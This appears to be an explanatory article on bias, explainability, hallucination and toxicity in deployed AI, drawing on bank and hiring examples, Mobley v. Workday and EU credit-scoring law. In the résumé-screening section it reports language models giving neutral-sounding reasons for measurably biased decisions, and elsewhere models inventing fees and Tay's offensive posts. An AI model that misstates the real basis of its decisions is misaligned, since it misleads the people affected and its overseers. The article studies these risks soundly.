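# Bias, Explainability, Hallucination and Toxicity as Risk Categories in Deployed Foundation Models

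## The four risks and the two kinds of model

Companies and public bodies that use artificial intelligence usually keep a written list of its risks, which often includes bias, lack of explainability, hallucination and toxicity. Bias and explainability were already on these lists when most business AI scored loan applications or flagged suspicious payments. Organisations added hallucination and toxicity when they adopted large models that write text. Whether the four risks are separate, and whether it makes sense to call two old and two new, depends on what each term means and the kind of model it describes.

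### A scoring model and an assistant

Take an ordinary retail bank with two AI systems, one that scores loan applications and one that answers customers' questions.

The loan-scoring system is a predictive model, meaning a model trained for one task that returns a score or a label from a fixed set. It takes the same inputs for every applicant, such as income, existing debts and payment history, and returns one number, the estimated chance that the applicant will repay. A few years later, the bank can count the model's errors by comparing its estimates with which borrowers kept up their payments and which defaulted. It can't do this for the applicants it rejected, because it never learns whether they would have repaid.

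The customer-service assistant runs on a foundation model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which introduced the term, defines it as any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A customer can type anything into the assistant, which replies in sentences. Many replies to "can I pay this loan off early?" would be acceptable and many more would not, and the bank often never learns which kind the customer received. The same model may also draft the bank's letters and summarise its complaints. Foundation models and generative AI overlap but are not the same. The 2021 report counts BERT, a model used largely to classify text, as a foundation model, while NIST, the US standards institute, notes that some generative AI is not built on foundation models. The risks of hallucination and toxicity apply to generative models.

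Who built the model matters too. A developer trains a model, and a deployer uses it in a product or a decision. The bank may well be both for its loan-scoring model, but it has probably bought the model behind its assistant. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the financial industry, found that 63% of firms ran internal workflows on outside foundation models. Both of the bank's uses are common. AI customer support had reached at least the pilot stage at 74% of firms, and credit risk modelling with AI at 54%. Banks in the European Union also use AI for both purposes, according to the European Banking Authority's *Special topic* on artificial intelligence.

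### What the four words mean

| Risk | Meaning | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | A systematic and unjustified difference in how a system treats or portrays groups of people | The scoring model refuses applicants from one district more often than equally creditworthy applicants from another |
| Lack of explainability | Nobody can give an understandable and true account of why the system produced an output | The bank refuses a loan and cannot tell the applicant which facts counted against her |
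| Hallucination | Generated content that is false, or unsupported by the source it should rest on, and that the system presents as true | The assistant tells a customer that early repayment is free when the contract sets a fee |
| Toxicity | Generated content that is hateful, abusive, threatening or otherwise offensive to those who read it | The assistant answers a complaint with an insult about the customer's nationality |

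Bias is a pattern across many outputs. A single refused loan doesn't prove bias, because the applicant may have been a poor risk, so researchers compare refusal rates. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) audited four open-source language models acting as mortgage underwriters. The researchers took real US mortgage applications and gave the models versions with identical finances but different census tracts (neighbourhood-sized areas), some minority and some White. Three of the four models refused the minority-tract versions significantly more often, by as much as 20.6 percentage points.

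In another mortgage experiment, reported in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a language model instead approved applicants with typically Black and typically White names at the same rates for a given credit score. The earlier study used neighbourhoods rather than names as the cue, and a different model, so neither result refutes the other. Equal approval rates also don't show that a model makes sound lending decisions. A version of the second study's model without the later stages of training had no racial gap, but only because it approved every application regardless of credit score, which made it unusable for a bank. Both experiments used a foundation model to do a predictive model's job, so the distinction between the two kinds of system depends on how they are used as much as on how they are built.

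Identifying a hallucination requires only one output and a reference to check it against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) split an output *y* into the set of its factual claims, *C(y)*, and judge each claim true, false or unknown against a chosen reference, which may be a document, a database or the facts of the world. The output counts as a hallucination if *C(y)* contains at least one false claim. For example, a reply from the assistant with four correct statements about a loan and one wrong fee would count as a hallucination.

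Whether an answer counts as a hallucination depends on the reference it is checked against. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher testing summaries would mark that reply as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one testing general knowledge would mark it correct. Similarly, if the bank's assistant works from last year's price list, it can repeat the list perfectly and still give the customer a false price.

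Researchers also disagree about claims that no one can check. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor rules out. Their example of an intrinsic hallucination is a summary that dates the first Ebola vaccine's approval to 2021 when the article says 2019. An extrinsic hallucination may be true. Liu and colleagues would only label such a claim unknown. For a bank, the wider definition, which counts these claims as hallucinations, is safer, because an assistant that promises a discount mentioned nowhere in the bank's terms causes trouble before anyone establishes whether the discount exists.

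Toxicity can also be seen in a single output, but it is judged by how people react. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses the word as an umbrella term for hate speech, violent speech and abusive language, and offers no more precise definition. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) explains that toxicity depends on ethical and social norms, which nobody can write down exactly enough for a machine to apply. As a proxy, researchers have commonly used the score from Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates how readers will react to a text. According to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), the tool defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. A text counts as toxic if it scores above 0.5.

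That score is a probability, not a measure of how bad the text is. *Machine Learning Suites for Online Toxicity Detection* (2018) describes an apology on Twitter that scored 0.77, apparently because it contained the word "suck". Pasting the apology in twice raised the score to 0.82.

Poor explainability differs from the other three risks because it may not show in the output. A refusal can be fair, correct and politely worded and still leave the bank with no idea why the model produced it. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, defines explainability as the ability to give an understandable rationale that suits the context and includes the key factors. The definition does not require the rationale to be true. This is a serious omission for foundation models, because they will generate a fluent reason for anything on request, and that reason may have little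 to do with what produced the output.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason matches the real cause. Ji and colleagues use the word for a text's agreement with its source, the opposite of hallucination, and both uses are common. Stated reasons can also be too vague to be useful. *Hidden in the Reasons* found that when its models were instructed to avoid bias, the gap between minority and White tracts widened in one denial code, "Other", which an applicant can hardly contest.

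### Where the concerns came from

Fairness and explanation grew into research fields in the 2010s, largely around models that score and classify people. Fairness matters when a credit score sorts large numbers of people by a single rule, and applicants who are refused want an explanation. In *AI Risk Atlas*, Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) recount how IBM Research developed ways to measure and reduce unfairness and opacity in non-generative models before generative AI became widespread. That research led to open-source toolkits, and by 2019 IBM researchers had published work on one for fairness and another for explanations. The toolkits did not at first cover risks specific to generative models, such as hallucination, which researchers and worried members of the public pointed out early on.

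Ji and colleagues trace the term "hallucination" to computer vision, where it described a useful technique for sharpening blurred images by filling in plausible detail. Later researchers used it to name an error. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) applied it to captions that mention objects absent from the picture, and found that the models with the best scores on standard caption tests did not always hallucinate less. In machine translation, the term meant output unrelated to the source sentence. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) reported that human readers found substantial amounts of hallucinated content in the summaries from every neural system they examined.

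All of this happened before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Each of these tasks had a source, either an image or a text, and the error was a departure from it. As models improved and people began asking them questions without supplying a document, the meaning of "hallucination" widened to include fluent statements that are false. Liu and colleagues document this change, which explains why two people can both report a "hallucination rate" and mean different things.

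Toxicity as a risk category came from content moderation, where people wrote the offensive text. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected human judgements on more than 100,000 Wikipedia comments, trained a classifier to recognise personal attacks, and ran it over 63 million more comments. They found that most of the attacks did not come from a few malicious users. Perspective API followed in the same line of work, and newspapers including *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* used it as a first filter on readers' comments. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) then used Perspective's score to test language models for toxic output.

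Microsoft released an experimental chatbot called Tay on Wednesday, 23 March 2016. By Friday, the company's head of research was apologising for Tay's "offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). The AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, lists the company's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), under an incident of racist, sexist and antisemitic posts.

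Hallucination and toxicity predate the foundation models that made them well known. They were rare in business systems, however, because a model that can only return a number cannot produce a made-up fee or an insult to a customer.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Lists of AI risks use the word "risk" loosely. In safety work, a hazard is something that could cause harm, harm is the damage itself, and risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines risk the same way. By that standard, hallucination is a hazard, and the harm comes when a customer believes the model's false statement and loses money.

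Some invented figures show why the difference matters. Suppose the assistant handles 200,000 conversations a month and misstates a fee in one of every thousand, giving 200 wrong answers. If a quarter of those customers act on the error and lose €20 each, the expected loss is €1,000 a month. If the error instead concerns the deadline for withdrawing from a mortgage, and the same fifty customers lose €10,000 each, the expected loss is €500,000 a month, even though the hallucination rate is the same. A hallucination benchmark measures only how often the hazard occurs, so the deployer has to estimate the resulting loss.

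The four risks differ in how directly they cause harm. An insult does harm as soon as someone reads it. Unjustified refusals harm the people refused, even if they never discover the pattern. A missing explanation does harm mostly indirectly, by leaving an applicant unable to correct a mistake or challenge a decision.

How a bank classifies a problem affects who has to deal with it. The scoring model's owner in the credit department is responsible if the model is biased, but if the assistant hallucinates, the bank can blame the developer, and the developer can blame the way the bank set the assistant up. Garvey and colleagues found no agreement on who should be responsible. Regulators most often placed primary responsibility on the financial institution (38%), but only 18% of industry respondents and 16% of AI vendors agreed; both groups preferred to decide case by case. The AI Act also divides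 the roles less neatly than the terms "developer" and "deployer" suggest. Its "provider" includes a company that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, so a bank that builds a branded assistant on someone else's model would seem to be both the assistant's provider and its deployer.

The label also determines which test to use. Stanford HAI illustrates fairness with a bank that compares approval and error rates across demographic groups, and factuality with a company that tests its language models on a set of factual questions. Neither test can replace the other, because approval rates don't measure whether the assistant quotes the right fee, and a loan score contains no statement to fact-check.

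EU law treats the bank's two systems very differently. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, classifies an AI system that scores a person's creditworthiness for a consumer loan or mortgage as high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban, but not an assistant that explains the application form. The high-risk duties for credit scoring apply only from 2 December 2027, after an amendment of July 2026 described in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The assistant is already subject to a transparency rule. According to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers have had to make sure since 2 August 2026 that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach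 €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The category here depends on how the system is used, whatever the underlying model. The assistant can explain terminology, and even tell applicants how a particular answer would affect their chances, without being classed as high-risk. If the bank lets it take part in assessing applicants, it falls under the same rules as the scoring model.

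## Bias: automated screening of job applicants

Employers use AI to screen large numbers of job applicants, and those they reject rarely learn why. The leading US court case is *Mobley v. Workday*, before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen applications. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1230, 2026) cites the plaintiffs' figures that people sent more than 356 million applications through the software in 2024, and employers made over 27 million offers.

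### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, and his résumé lists a degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He sued in February 2023, alleging that he had applied without success for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools. Lin recounts his claims in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Mobley sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, which suggests that no human read it. He argues that Workday's tools learn from biased data and pick up employers' existing prejudices, and that the personality tests some employers add screen out people with depression.

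Mobley's hundred rejections are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. By the plaintiffs' own figures, applicants get about one offer for every thirteen applications. If every application independently had that chance of success, roughly one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offer. Real chances vary widely by job and person, so among millions of applicants some would have Mobley's record even without bias. Only a comparison of groups can show whether the software treats them differently.

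Workday first argued that the discrimination laws apply to employers, not to software vendors like itself. Those laws, however, define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024 Lin ruled that a vendor can be an agent if its customers hand it a job that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. By contrast, she said, the maker of a spreadsheet program would not be liable if an employer used it to sort applicants by date of birth and delete everyone over forty, because the program plays no part in choosing whom to hire.

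Lin also raised a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers using it don't know that it does. Because the employers don't intend to discriminate, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination if the vendor couldn't be.

At that stage Lin had to take Mobley's factual allegations as true, so she did not decide whether Workday's tools discriminate. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because nothing in the complaint suggested that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. She let his disparate impact claims proceed. A practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but falls more heavily on a protected group, regardless of intent.

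In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and were denied "employment recommendations". Workday replied that nobody belonged to the group because it makes no recommendations. Lin pointed to a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The standard at this stage is low, and meeting it only means that potential members receive notice of the case.

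Workday has since lost several rulings. In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants, as well as existing employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive, 2026). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants cannot. In June, Lin let claims under California law proceed against Workday nationwide because the company has its headquarters in that state, according to *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (Miller, 2026). She then refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age question.

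One ruling may matter more for the evidence. A federal judge found that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias-testing data, so the company does not have to hand it over, according to Law360's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked Lin to certify class actions covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday contends that for most members of the collective, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and lack of replies from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that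 had not.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway, and a few applicants' recollections could not reveal a moderate difference in rates. But according to Workday, the plaintiffs' own expert did not analyse age at all, because the data obtained from the company does not include it. To win, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity through measurement, identify the practice behind it and prove that the practice caused it.

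### The selection-rate ratio

The usual measure in US employment law is the selection-rate ratio, also called the impact ratio. It is the share of applicants selected from one group divided by the share selected from the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool advances 200 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 140 of 1,000 from another, the rates are 20% and 14%, and the ratio is 0.14 / 0.20 = 0.70. Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The tool would have had to advance 160 applicants from the second group to reach 0.80.

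The rule is only a rough guide, since small samples can produce low ratios by chance. A standard significance test divides the gap between the two selection rates by its expected random variation. In this example the result is about 3.6, well above the usual threshold of 1.96. If 20 of 100 applicants in one group and 14 of 100 in the other were selected instead, the ratio would still be 0.70, but the result would fall to about 1.1, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

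It also matters which applicants the calculation includes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million real applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Mobley's complaint mentions pymetrics as one of the tests that Workday's tools draw on, although the study did not examine Workday's own features. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers typically rejected the rest.

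Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a seemingly acceptable ratio of 0.90. But people apply for particular jobs, and when the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough Black applicants to analyse showed a significant disparity, with a ratio below 0.80. About a quarter of all applications from Black candidates went to these positions. For Asian candidates, the figures were 5.3% of positions and about 15% of applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 40,000 more applications would have gone forward.

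These results are unlikely to be noise. The researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran; without the correction, the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants would have been 17.6%. The adverse impact appeared even though pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model before using it, and the games contained no names or other overt signs of race. The main weakness is that about 60% of applicants did not state their race, which the researchers think makes their totals too low.

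In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana, one of the study's lead authors, explains that the average can mislead because a model might select too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, and the two errors would cancel out. This is a problem for employers who rely on a vendor's audit. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, but its guidance does not address the difference between pooled and position-level ratios. Bana also warns that the hiring firm bears the legal exposure, though under Lin's reasoning in *Mobley*, the vendor may share it.

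The study is also relevant to Mobley's repeated rejections. Among applicants who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, with no single vendor screening them. In that experiment, the rejections appeared independent. Screening by a shared vendor can therefore shut the same person out repeatedly. This is harmful even when it affects every group equally, and the selection-rate ratio does not detect it.

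### Why fairness measures conflict

The selection-rate ratio doesn't account for whether the people selected could do the job. An employer might reasonably prefer a measure that does, but there are several, and the employer usually can't satisfy them all at once.

Suppose we know which applicants are suited to a job. Three further measures then become available:

- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of selected applicants who are suited.
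- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of suited applicants whom the tool rejects.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsuited applicants whom it selects.

Let *p* be the base rate, the share of the whole group that is suited. Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), showed that these quantities are tied together:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

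The identity follows from counting. In a group of *N* people, *pN* are suited, and the tool selects (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. For every suited person it selects, it also selects (1 − PPV) / PPV unsuited ones. Dividing the number of unsuited people selected by the total number of unsuited people, (1 − p) × *N*, gives the identity.

Suppose two groups of 2,000 applicants have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.3 for both.

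| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suited applicants | 1,000 | 600 |
| Suited and selected | 700 | 420 |
| Unsuited and selected | 175 | 105 |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Selection rate | 43.75% | 26.25% |

Selected applicants are equally likely to be suited to the job in both groups, and suited applicants are equally likely to be selected. However, an unsuited applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to be selected as one from group B, and the selection-rate ratio is 0.60, below the four-fifths threshold.

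The employer can correct one of these figures only by changing another. To lower group A's false positive rate to 7.5% while keeping the PPV at 80%, the tool would have to reject 70% of group A's suited applicants. Raising group B's false positive rate to 17.5% instead, with its false negative rate unchanged, would lower its PPV to about 63%. When base rates differ, a tool avoids this conflict only if it selects no unsuited applicants or no suited ones.

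Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as White ones to have been labelled higher risk. The developer answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed. Someone could lose their freedom because of a false positive in court, whereas a false positive in hiring gives an unsuited applicant an interview, so job applicants have more reason to care about the false negative rate.

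The conflict is mathematical, but the base rates that produce it may be unreliable. An employer, like a lender, never sees how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Some tools do not use performance at all. If a tool defines "suited" as resembling current staff, as the pymetrics models roughly did, a lower base rate for one group may only reflect whom the company hired in the past.

### When a language model reads the résumés

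An employer can now give the job posting and résumé to a foundation model instead of using a purpose-built one. As in the mortgage experiments, researchers test these systems by changing only the details that indicate an applicant's race or gender.

Early results pointed to familiar racial and gender discrimination. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models that turn texts into lists of numbers and rank résumés by how closely their numbers match those of a job description. Across more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions, the models favoured names associated with White people in 85.1% of cases and names associated with women in only 11.1%.

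Chat models, which can follow an instruction not to discriminate, seemed to do better. In earlier experiments, adding a sentence or two against bias to the prompt removed most of it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this would hold in conditions closer to real hiring. They used commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and several open ones. One set of materials was 111 real IT résumés, with names changed to signal race and gender. The models acted as screening agents and answered yes or no on whether to interview each applicant, sometimes after writing brief reasoning. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

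In the simple version of the test, the models showed little bias. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, despite the warnings. Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

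This is the opposite of what Wilson and Caliskan found and of what Mobley alleges. One kind of system ranks documents by similarity and the other answers a question after training on how to respond to people, but neither study shows that this difference explains the reversal. Later models are not all biased in the same direction either, and most of those in *Hidden in the Reasons* disfavoured minority neighbourhoods. An employer can't assume it knows the direction of the bias in advance, and bias in either direction creates legal risk. US law protects White and male applicants as well, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) the Supreme Court unanimously held that members of majority groups do not face a higher burden of proof.

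The same gap in percentage points is more serious when an employer interviews a smaller share of applicants. If two groups have interview rates of 62% and 50%, the selection-rate ratio is 0.81, which just passes the four-fifths rule. If the rates are 20% and 8%, the gap is still twelve points, but the ratio is 0.40, which fails.

Removing names does not solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks took anonymised résumés and added membership of the alumni technology network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). This cue was enough to make the models biased. The researchers acknowledge that a college can signal prestige and region as well as race. But Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse, and his lawyers argue that screening software could have inferred his race from it.

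The models gave neutral-sounding justifications for measurably biased decisions, so a recruiter who checked the explanation for each candidate would have found nothing wrong. An employer can detect such bias by comparing outcomes across many applications, with the exact prompt it plans to use. Whether written reasoning can be trusted more generally is a question of explainability.

Karvonen and Marks found a more reliable fix, which edits the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They ran the model on pairs of texts that differed in race or gender and averaged the activations for each group at each layer. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the space of activations that tracks race or gender. When the model then read a real résumé, they moved its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the groups, without changing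 anything else.

This edit usually cut the gap to under 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. It also reduced the bias from college names, although the researchers had found the directions using separate, synthetic texts. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly, by less than 0.5% for two of the open models and by between 1% and 3.7% for Gemma-3. But the method requires access to the model's internals. An employer that rents a closed model can change the prompt and measure the results, but only the developer can make this edit.

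### Stereotypes in text

A hiring model that rejects too many women causes what researchers call an allocational harm, because its unequal decisions affect who gets something of value. A model that writes every nurse as "she" and every engineer as "he" causes a representational harm, because it portrays groups unfairly even if it decides nothing. Predictive models mostly cause allocational harms, while foundation models can cause both kinds. Safety filters that flag text in minority dialects more often also treat people unequally, though their purpose is to control toxicity.

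The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (*BBQ*; Parrish et al., 2021) is a common test for stereotypes. It contains over 58,000 multiple-choice questions on nine social categories, including age, race, gender and disability. One item describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a ride on a phone and asks who was uncomfortable using it. The options are the grandfather, the grandson and "unknown". The first version of the passage doesn't include the answer, so "unknown" is correct. The second adds a sentence that gives the answer, which sometimes fits the stereotype and sometimes contradicts it.

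The first version tests whether a model guesses from a stereotype when it has no evidence, and the second tests whether it keeps to the stereotype when the passage contradicts it. A model that always answered "unknown" would score perfectly on the first version and fail the second.

BBQ's bias score measures how often a model guesses and which way its guesses lean, then multiplies the two. Suppose a model gets 100 questions whose text doesn't reveal the answer. It correctly answers "unknown" to 80 and guesses on 20, following the stereotype 15 times. The lean is 2 × 15/20 − 1 = 0.5, on a scale from −1 (always against the stereotype) to 1 (always with it). Multiplying by the 20% error rate gives a bias score of 0.1. In tests by Parrish and colleagues, models of the time were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate, on average, when the correct answer matched a stereotype than when it went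 against one.

A good BBQ score is weak evidence that a model will screen job applicants fairly. The benchmark supplies a correct answer to each question, whereas two similar résumés may have no correct ranking. The models in Karvonen and Marks's experiment gave neutral reasons while favouring one group, and a test that only checks for stereotyped statements would have missed this. Conversely, a tool that selects men and women at equal rates may still write reference letters that praise men for leadership and women for kindness.

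### Two federal positions on bias

US law on unequal decisions is now divided. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII, the main employment discrimination law, in 1991. If a practice has a disparate impact, the employer must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. In effect, a disparity in the ratio of selection rates between groups prompts scrutiny of a screening tool, and the employer must then show that the tool predicts something relevant to the job.

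President Trump signed an executive order against disparate impact liability on 23 April 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, he directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment laws, to stop using the theory. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC would close pending complaints based on disparate impact alone. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and applicants can still sue. Lin's ruling that the age law protects applicants from disparate impact came almost a year after the order.

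Trump's order rests on the argument that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to count people by race and adjust their decisions to avoid lawsuits, which is itself unequal treatment. The identity above partly supports this argument, since an accurate tool can fail the four-fifths rule when base rates differ. Defenders of the liability reply that the business-necessity defence already allows for this, and that intent is often too hard to prove. *Mobley* supports the second point, because Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims for lack of evidence of what Workday intended, and a predictive model has no intentions of its own. Without disparate impact, the federal claims that survived her 2024 ruling would have failed too.

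Separately, in July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts output, citing an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. It covers federal purchases, so it does not regulate a private employer's screening tool.

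Supporters argue that taxpayers should not fund models that trade accuracy for a political aim. Critics object that there is no agreed test for neutrality, and that a government that decides what counts as ideological will favour its own views. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, urged AI companies to resist the policy on free-speech grounds. Critics also worry that developers will drop useful work against discrimination to protect their contracts.

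The two ideas of bias sometimes lead to the same answer. Answering "unknown" when a passage gives no evidence about the grandfather should meet both BBQ's standard and the administration's. The two standards are more likely to conflict over a request for pictures of engineers, where a developer has to choose between reflecting the present workforce and showing a more balanced one.

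## Explainability: a refused phone contract and the right to reasons

A phone company refused an Austrian woman, identified in court papers as CK, a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. The rating came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments to other businesses. CK tried to find out how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at it, and the dispute ended up in the EU's highest court.

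### What the court required

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court found this disclosure inadequate in October 2019, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The ruling was final, but Dun & Bradstreet disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, and CK took the city to court.

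The information the company gave CK was also open to doubt. According to it, her credit standing was very good, but she had been refused the contract because she was assessed as unable to pay €10 a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert thought the company should also disclose the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this.

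In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data clearly enough for her to understand which data it used, even if the system is complicated. Sending her the formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either one. The judges suggested telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. They linked the duty to explain to the right to contest an automated decision, which is hard to use effectively without knowing the reasons for the decision.

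The CJEU held that if the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described to CK, the company had to explain how it arrived at the real one. A clear and plausible account of a different calculation would not be enough. Stanford HAI's definition of explainability does not require the explanation to describe the calculation actually used.

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if that access would expose a trade secret. The CJEU rejected this blanket rule. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that claims secrecy must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in that case. CK may therefore never see the formula, but the authority or court can compare it with the explanation she received.

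The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU ruled that a score can itself be such a decision if the business that receives it relies on it heavily. A credit agency can therefore owe an explanation even though its client is the one that refuses the customer. If a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, the right may not apply.

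### The American duty and Article 86

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to state the principal reasons specifically, so it is not enough to tell an applicant that she did not reach the qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and it lets a lender write "length of residence" without explaining how or why this counted against her. An American applicant gets a shorter answer than CK was entitled to, but doesn't have to show that the decision was automated.

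The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022) applied this duty to AI, announcing that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders may not pick reasons from the checklist on its sample forms if those reasons aren't the real ones.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the dozens of documents the regulator withdrew on 12 May 2025. The agency's acting head, Russell Vought, wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", in a notice quoted in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. The circulars interpreted the statute and Regulation B, and withdrawing them changed neither. A lender that gives false reasons still breaks the law, though it has less cause to expect the CFPB to act.

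The EU's AI Act adds a right that covers some decisions the GDPR does not. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page gives the current text, which covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, including those that score creditworthiness. The right can therefore apply even when a loan officer makes the final decision. The person affected can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR would take priority in a case like CK's.

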